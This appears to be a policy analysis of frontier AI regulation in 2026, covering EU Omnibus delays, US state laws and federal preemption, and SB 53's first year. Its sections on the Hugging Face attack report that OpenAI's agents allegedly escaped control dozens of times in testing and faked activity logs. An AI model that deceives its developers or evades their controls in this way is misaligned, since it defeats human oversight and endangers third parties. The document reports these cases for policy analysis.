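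Suppose a modest law is worth 4 units to the public. If the legislature rejects it, there is a 30% chance of a bad law that does 2 units of net harm, and some chance of a better law worth 10 units. Rejecting the modest law then makes sense only if the chance of the better law is above 46%.

The case for waiting depends on Congress passing a better law before a disaster happens, and on a bad state law doing lasting damage before Congress could override it. Salib assumes that no better law is coming and that passing a modest one doesn't prevent a better one later.

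Salib's predictions have mostly held so far. He predicted that states would copy a well-drafted law instead of writing incompatible ones, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's law aligns directly with California's. He also expected no federal safety law soon, and Congress had passed none by December 2026. However, members of both parties proposed one, the FRONTIER Act, only 13 months after he wrote.

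California's experience gives less support to his claim about rejected bills. A year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, the state passed SB 53, which was better for critics who had found SB 1047 too burdensome, though weaker for people who wanted outside audits. In New York, the governor won changes by threatening a veto. Rejecting a bill can therefore be a way of bargaining if the same legislature is willing to try again, though in California it meant a year without a frontier law.

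### Stepping stone or substitute

The case for a weak law depends partly on whether it makes a stronger one more likely or less likely. A weak law can build expertise, reveal dangerous incidents, or make politicians more comfortable with regulating AI.

Psychologists have tested a similar idea on individuals, that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) combined the experiments and found mixed results, including some opposite to the prediction. Legislatures may also behave differently from individuals.

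American drug law became stronger in steps. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned mislabelled medicines but didn't require companies to test them for safety. In 1933 its enforcers exhibited harmful products that they couldn't stop under the act. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The weak law had created an agency that could explain what was missing, but Congress might not have passed a stronger law without the deaths.

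Cigarette labelling is closer to a case of a weak law replacing a stronger rule. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission planned to require strong health warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress instead passed a law in 1965 that required a mild warning on packets, barred regulators from requiring any other there, and blocked the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements for several years. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, but the Food and Drug Administration didn't gain broad power over tobacco until 2009.

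These two cases suggest that a weak law is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it produces evidence of its own failures and leaves other authorities free to act. They don't prove it, because public opinion may have led to both the weak law and the strong one. The same is true of the AI laws. Illinois adopted California's approach within a year and added an audit, but concern about AI was growing anyway, so Illinois might have acted without California's example.

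### How long repairs can take

Legislatures have taken decades to repair both strict laws and weak ones. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament later dropped the flag, but light motor vehicles still needed a person in front until 1896. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), an article on what past regulation can teach AI lawmakers, describes the Red Flag Acts as a failure.

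The American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had the opposite fault. It let about 60,000 chemicals stay on sale without a safety review. It also made bans so hard to justify that a federal court threw out most of the government's asbestos ban in 1991. Congress didn't fix the act until 2016.

### The EU's 2026 Omnibus

The EU changed its AI Act much faster. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties on high-risk uses were due to begin.

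| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products, such as lifts | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from December 2026 |
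| AI products built on a general-purpose model by the same company | AI Office supervises | AI Office has sole authority, including over companies in the same group, with exceptions |

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes the head of an association of testing companies as saying that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities. Without them, outside assessors couldn't get official recognition.

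Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the governments' delay more important than the missing standards, because companies could have shown compliance in other ways. In June 2025, Frazier had cited a warning about this from Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser, who doubted that governments short of money would choose AI regulation over public services.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause the month before. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that lawmakers sped up the Omnibus because industry and member states worried they would not be ready. The companies had also wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, but the EU kept those on schedule.

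Critics disagree about whether the Omnibus went too far. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* says the Omnibus should never have happened, because it weakened safeguards that hadn't started to apply. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) says the Act regulates too heavily and calls the changes mostly cosmetic.

The new dates look mainly like a correction, because the EU hadn't built the system that companies needed to comply. But softening the duty on staff knowledge wasn't necessary to solve that problem. Caroli notes that a separate amendment could have changed the dates in as little as a couple of months. The negotiators also rejected some of the loosening, restoring a duty to register systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The ban on sexual images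 is clearly a correction, since it responds to a harm that spread after the Act passed.

The delay also permanently exempts more products. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties. If companies launch 50 such tools a month, the 16-month delay exempts 800 more. A company loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason not to fix a serious fault.

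The EU has shown that it can quickly change a timetable and ban a new abuse. But its duties for high-risk AI systems have never applied, so we don't yet know whether it can find and repair one that works badly. Colorado has also rewritten its AI law.

### Nuclear power

Critics of regulation often cite American nuclear power as an example of rules that only became stricter. Nuclear plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Critics say this prevents nuclear power from becoming cheap, because whenever costs fall, it becomes reasonable to demand more protection. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public blames them for accidents but not for plants that are never built. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered many changes to existing plants. Strict rules may have caused deaths if they led utilities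 to burn more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

Researchers disagree about how much regulation raised the cost of building nuclear plants. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision may have been a response to regulation.

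Some changes also eased regulation. In the 1980s the commission adopted a rule that made it weigh the cost of most new requirements for existing plants. But two other changes came more than 40 years after Three Mile Island. In 2024 Congress passed a law to make licensing more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

Nuclear rules tightened after an accident, while the EU postponed its AI rules after companies and governments complained. So neither critics nor supporters of frontier AI laws can assume that the rules will only get stricter, even if they start out weak.

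### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters must then show that the law still works, and critics don't need to assemble a majority to repeal it. But a good law can also expire through inaction. In July 2023, the American programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because one senator blocked a quick vote on an extension that the House had passed almost unanimously. A law that needs renewal every five years, with an 80% chance each time, has only a 51% chance of surviving three renewals. An auditor might hesitate to train staff for a law that could soon expire.

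A law can also make renewal the default. The AI Act lets the Commission update certain details, including the compute threshold for systemic risk. This power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal keeps the power from expiring by accident, but the power can then continue indefinitely without anyone examining it.

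Scheduled reviews keep a law in force while officials check whether it works. For example, the European Commission must regularly review the AI Act's list of banned practices. Reviews take staff time and give lobbyists repeated chances to weaken the law. They may also achieve nothing if the reviewer can only make recommendations, as with California's yearly review of SB 53.

### Principles and rules

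Legislators can also make a law last longer by writing a broad principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", instead of a detailed rule that prescribes a particular test. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explain that rules are easier to enforce than principles and give developers more certainty about what they must do, but rules go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

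For example, a rule might require two weeks of testing for whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. An inspector could check the dates in a few minutes, but developers would still have to test for two weeks even after someone developed a better test that took two days. A principle requiring "adequate" testing would allow the better test immediately. It would also let a developer claim that two hours was adequate, and the regulator would need experts to prove otherwise.

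Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, overseeing developers closely, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. They assume that developers know best how to improve safety but have incentives that conflict with the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. If regulators can't judge those practices, principles leave too much to the developers, so Schuett and colleagues say governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise. Principles are a poor way to save money on regulation because they move much of the work from the legislature to the regulator.

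## State laws and federal preemption in the United States

Congress can preempt state AI laws because, under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. But Congress has not enacted a frontier AI statute. If it barred state laws without replacing them, developers would return to the no-regulation baseline. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that a preemption clause with "no meaningful federal standard" is a moratorium, and that she wouldn't support one.

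### One state law under three kinds of preemption

Suppose one state requires frontier developers to report serious incidents within 48 hours, a second allows 15 days, and a third has no such law. A *moratorium* stops states from enforcing their AI laws and creates no federal rule. *Full preemption* replaces the state rules with a single federal one, such as a 72-hour deadline. *Floor preemption* sets the same federal deadline but leaves stricter state rules, such as the 48-hour deadline, in force.

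| What Congress does | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 hours | 15 days | No duty |
| Moratorium | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Full preemption | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Floor preemption | 48 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Full preemption loosens the first state's rule and tightens the other two, so it can improve safety overall if most states have weak laws or none, but not if the federal standard is trivial. If Congress required only a one-page statement each year, full preemption would differ little from a moratorium.

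A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose a state requires incidents that injure someone to be reported within 48 hours, while the federal law allows 72 hours but also covers theft of a model. A court comparing the laws as a whole would have to decide whether the state's shorter deadline matters more than the federal law's broader coverage. If it compared them duty by duty instead, it could require injuries to be reported within 48 hours and thefts within 72. Congress could prevent years of lawsuits by specifying which method courts should use.

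### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption was a pure moratorium. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. As the New York Law Journal (2025) explains, the moratorium would have overridden laws meant to reduce bias, ensure accuracy or promote transparency, so its reach went far beyond frontier safety. If developers release a new generation of models every six months, it would have lasted for 20 generations. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Supporters then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

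President Trump next acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), as saying that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

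An executive order can't repeal a statute, as Butler says, but it can make legislators more cautious. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the laws it considered onerous.

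In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House framework calls AI development inherently interstate and says states shouldn't regulate it. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, but the framework says they shouldn't penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully. If Congress wrote that last provision broadly enough to block negligence suits, victims would have less protection than under the no-regulation baseline.

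The Federal Trade Commission made a different argument in a proposed policy statement that it released for comment in July 2026. It said that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Preemption is implied when a court finds that a state law conflicts with federal law, even though Congress wrote no preemption clause. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, so the theory would have little force until a judge accepted it.

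### Utah and Colorado

Utah's HB 286 would have applied to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. They would also have needed a child-protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably use.

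In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the only reason it failed. Voters don't seem to have punished Fiefia for it, since he beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

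Congress had not yet passed a frontier law that could have replaced the Utah bill, so Utah was left without one, as it would have been under a moratorium. Its legislature can still try again, though.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered the use of AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

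Critics of state regulation can point out that Colorado passed a burdensome law, and supporters can answer that the state itself repaired it within two years. Both may be right. The lawsuits make it hard to tell whether legislators changed their minds about the policy or gave in to pressure. Because no judge ruled, the federal government's legal arguments remain untested.

### The three-year freeze

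In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. In exchange, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits every six months.

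Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office named two California laws the draft would displace, one on summaries of training data and one on watermarks for AI content. According to the document, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State officials would mostly lose the power to enforce those laws, although the draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

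Trahan defended the expiry date as a way to make Congress check whether the law was working. She contrasted it with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, which Congress has never had to renew. But the draft's audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress had not renewed the law by then, states would have regained their powers as the federal protections ended.

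More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the freeze, including 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI safeguards, said the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling.

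### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the safety part of the June draft, has a narrower preemption clause. Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, rules on companies that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own AI purchases. Whistleblower protections aren't among the three areas, so California's would probably survive. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that criticised the June clause, supports the July bill, according to Capitol Releases.

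The clause has three serious drafting problems.

The bill doesn't define "new", though a one-line definition would settle its meaning. The word could mean duties that states create after the bill passes, which would leave SB 53 in force, or any duties beyond those in federal law. The second reading better fits the words "adopt or enforce" and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which says that the clause is aimed at the three existing state frontier laws.

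The bill's duties apply only to companies that train models above 10^26 operations, but Section 9(b) protects any company that builds an AI model. Suppose a small developer's medical model tells patients to take the wrong dose. Section 9(b) might invalidate a state law requiring AI developers to report such errors, yet the company would owe the federal government no report. For that company, the clause would work like a moratorium. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson raises a similar concern about laws that protect patients and consumers.

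Carson also points out that preemption would begin at once, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer make developers follow their published frameworks, but the federal duty to have a framework would not start until 1 March 2028. If the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier that day, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

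Unlike the June freeze, Section 9(b) has no expiry date. If Congress got the federal standard wrong, states would need its permission to fix the problem.

### The plan for a floor and the new Congress

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would change Section 9(b) to floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she hadn't released the full text.

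If the bill's other main duties stayed the same, a floor would at first make little difference to the largest developers. California usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the bill's 72-hour deadline, and New York and Illinois have the same deadline as the bill. But the bill counts a company as "large" only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The company in the earlier example, with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI spending, falls below that threshold. Under Section 9(b) it would therefore no longer have to publish a framework, whereas under a floor it would keep its state duties.

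The larger difference concerns laws that states haven't written yet. Illinois might one day want its auditors to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough, not just whether the developer followed it. A floor would allow this for companies too small to need a federal verifier, while Section 9(b) as introduced would forbid it.

After the November elections, any federal law is more likely to set a floor, but Congress isn't necessarily more likely to pass one. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats as well as their Senate majority, and that Obernolte hadn't agreed to Trahan's changes. In June, Axios expected a Democratic House to use the party's own AI framework instead of a bipartisan deal. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need support from both parties even with every branch of the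 federal government involved.

The president, who has asked for one standard in place of 50, would also have to sign a floor into law. At a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, according to Keith. If they are right, states will keep legislating by default. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, which makes further state laws more likely.

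### How many laws are in the patchwork

Supporters of preemption say that companies can't reasonably follow a patchwork of state rules. But the 1,134 state bills that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted in 2025 cover AI generally. Only three states have laws written specifically for frontier developers. California's was the only one enacted when CCIA published its count in November 2025, and the only one in effect in early December 2026. Two other California laws, on training data and watermarks, apply to AI developers more widely.

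The three frontier laws differ, but a real conflict exists only when obeying one law means breaking another.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | How to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | From 2027 | From 2028 | One document covering every required subject |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Registration | No | From 2027 | From 2027 | File in both states |
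| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | One audit a year |
| Anonymous channel for safety staff | Yes | No | Yes | One channel |

None of these main duties conflict. The details could still come to differ, for example if New York's office changed its reporting rules or states counted training compute differently.

At the December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave an example of conflicting duties. Some online safety laws require websites to check users' ages but restrict the collection or storage of the personal information needed to do so. This is a real problem, but it comes from online safety laws, not frontier AI laws.

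The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends more on how different the laws are than on how many there are. Suppose a framework costs $2 million to write, and each additional state that copies the first adds $100,000 in filing and legal review. Complying in all 50 states then costs $6.9 million. If every state instead required a completely different framework, the cost would be $100 million, or a fifth of yearly revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

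Schruers also warned that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses most and might lead them to withdraw from some states. This is plausible for laws on uses of AI, which can apply to thousands of companies. But those laws are the most expensive part of the patchwork of state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of them in place.

### The estimate of $600 billion in savings

CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, which its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

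The $561 billion tax figure requires a very large effect on the economy. If the federal government collects about 17 cents of each extra dollar of output, roughly its average share, that revenue requires $3.3 trillion in extra output, or nearly 1% of everything the United States is likely to produce over the decade. Output would rise that much only if state laws would otherwise slow AI adoption substantially, preemption removed most of that delay, and the additional AI use made workers much more productive.

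If the true effect on output were a tenth as large, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion and the total savings about $95 billion. A budget estimate also leaves out any harm that the state laws would have prevented.

The estimate is about preempting state AI laws in general. It provides little evidence about the benefits of Section 9(b), because a hospital can use AI to schedule appointments whether or not Congress overrides a developer's duty to report catastrophes.

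### What states can test

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. This has already happened to some extent. Hendrix cites DLA Piper lawyers who found that the June draft drew on the three state frontier laws. Illinois's audit will also let Congress see whether such audits work before requiring them everywhere.

But comparing states is a poor way to measure whether frontier laws improve safety. A developer that writes a framework for California will probably use it everywhere, so its models will be no more dangerous in Texas. States can learn more about practical questions, such as whether companies can send useful reports within 72 hours.

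State legislatures also have poor incentives when harm crosses state borders. Utah has about 1% of the country's population. Suppose a Utah law would cost the state's residents $5 million a year and prevent $300 million in expected harm, spread evenly across the country. Utah's residents would receive only $3 million of the benefit, so a legislature that considered only them would reject the law. A state with no frontier developers could also pass a rule that costs companies elsewhere $100 million and prevents only $20 million in harm, because its own voters would pay little of the cost.

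One large state can protect people elsewhere if developers make their models safer for everyone instead of producing a special version for that state. But it can't require changes to a model they don't sell there, and it lacks the federal government's access to intelligence about foreign threats.

Fiefia accepts part of this argument. He wants states to keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections, giving people in every state the same minimum protection, and let courts resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law. Companies could still challenge a state rule if they couldn't obey both it and federal law.

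## What the first frontier AI laws have changed in practice

By December 2026, SB 53 had applied in California for eleven months and South Korea's AI Basic Act for ten. The EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied for sixteen months, but the Commission had been able to enforce them for only four. Companies had already been doing much of what these laws require, or had other reasons to start. Judging whether a law caused a change therefore requires estimating what would have happened without it.

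### Safety frameworks under SB 53

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its plan describes how it evaluates and reduces risks from cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company can therefore promise more in public than in the plan that the law makes binding.

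Most large developers had frameworks before the law required them. California's legislators said so in SB 53's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), where they called such frameworks an "industry best practice" but described some developers' reporting as inconsistent or insufficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists frameworks that Amazon, Google DeepMind and xAI published in 2025. xAI's is dated 20 August, almost six weeks before the governor signed SB 53. xAI may have published it because it had promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit, because it had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code, or because California's bill was before the legislature.

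SB 53 may matter more by stopping developers from abandoning their frameworks. The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* notes that large AI companies already routinely published details of new models, but that competition could lead some to lower their standards. This benefit would be hard to see. If each of five developers had a 10% yearly chance of dropping its framework without a legal requirement, there would still be a 59% chance that none did so in the first year, so a year in which every developer kept its framework would be little evidence of the law's effect.

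### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from doing things like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

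*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the framework required the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but the company also said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

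OpenAI complied only if it is right about both the framework's wording and the model's abilities. If there is a 60% chance that it reads the framework correctly and, independently, an 80% chance that the model lacks long-range autonomy, the chance that it complied is 48%.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act doesn't let private parties sue over noncompliance, so only the attorney general can take the question to court. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

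The Midas Project could have made its accusation without SB 53, since OpenAI had published its framework voluntarily. The law added the threat of a fine. It also gave companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewording its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

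### Incident reports and the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first major test of SB 53's reporting rules. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt, and SB 53 treats loss of control of a model as reportable only if it causes death or injury.

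That conclusion is open to question because the act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and an independent report found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The act excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. Officials would still have had to find that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

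A broader reporting duty might have given the state an earlier warning. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If the law had required OpenAI to report that activity within 15 days, California would have known weeks before the attack, provided OpenAI had recognised how serious the activity was.

Most of what the public knows about the attack came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI let outside researchers examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. SB 53 couldn't fill these gaps because it doesn't require an audit and didn't require a report in this case.

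Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. This is plausible because the bill would have required reports of some incidents in which a model acted on its own and raised the risk of severe harm, even if nobody was hurt. Such a report would not have prevented the attack, though, because it would have been filed afterward. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode went further, saying SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and more precautions against loss of control. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they didn't regret their opposition to the bill.

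After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems and compromise confidential information. This would cover the dangerous period before release, but the state would learn the results only if developers also had to report them.

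At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor receive them, possibly with redactions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen outside assessment. Some of the report's writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office, but their concern about incident reports fits what happened in July. Judged by its own aim, the law had a disappointing first year, because it did not cover the most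 informative accident of 2026.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California responded to the attack mainly through older laws. By 1 October, Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November he sued, asking a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from practices he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

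Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

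Officials elsewhere started inquiries without a frontier AI law. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the attorneys general of 15 states, including Iowa, Texas and Utah, were seeking information from OpenAI about the attack. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies. So Bonta could probably have sued without SB 53.

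This is good evidence for Abbott's view that general law already covers AI. It is weaker evidence that general law is enough, since Bonta sued four months after the attack and no court has ruled on his theory. If he wins, a judge could order changes at a developer after an accident that injured nobody, a remedy SB 53 doesn't provide. If he loses because public nuisance doesn't cover such risks, the case for a specific statute strengthens.

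### Signatures on the European Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included none of China's leading developers.

Most large Western developers chose to sign the Code rather than find their own way to comply, but it's unclear from this how much they changed. Several already had safety frameworks, so the Code's more important addition may be the report on each model that signatories send to the AI Office, which the public generally doesn't see in full. Meta, which didn't sign, is a possible comparison, but it had also published a safety framework before the Code was finished. Any differences between Meta and the signatories could reflect their attitudes to safety rather than the Code's effect,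 because companies that were already more careful may have been more willing to sign.

The number of fines is a poor early measure of the Act's effect, because a developer may fix a problem after a private question from the AI Office, without a public penalty. A demand for documents from the Commission wouldn't mean the developer had broken the law, and its answers might remain confidential.

### AI products that reached Europe late

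Several well-known AI products reached Europe months after other markets, but their makers or regulators mainly pointed to laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | Mainly privacy |
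| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Competition |

Ireland's data protection authority asked Google for more information about Bard. It also asked Meta to delay training its models on European users' posts, and Meta said it couldn't offer a good assistant without those posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open some features to their rivals.

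The first four products were already late before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Act's text was final in 2024, so companies might have held products back because they expected those duties. But Meta and Apple had little reason to hide such a motive, because both were openly criticising European rules at the time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, five days after the duties began. The duties therefore didn't make delay unavoidable, though one prompt launch can't show that the Act causes no delay, especially as the Commission couldn't yet impose fines.

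Comparing Britain with the EU is a rough way to tell which law delayed a product. Britain kept a privacy law much like the EU's after it left, but it has no AI Act or Digital Markets Act. If a product is late in both places, privacy law probably delayed it. If it is late only in the EU, another law is the more likely cause. This test can mislead, because Google opened Bard to British users in March 2023, before EU users, when the two privacy laws were nearly identical. The regulator's attitude must therefore matter as well as the law's text.

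Some delays have nothing to do with European law. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 applied worldwide, so Europeans would have waited for its next model even without the AI Act. If the companies' and regulators' explanations are accurate, repealing the Act wouldn't have brought any of the five products in the table to Europe sooner. Those cases are still fair evidence that European regulation as a whole can delay products.

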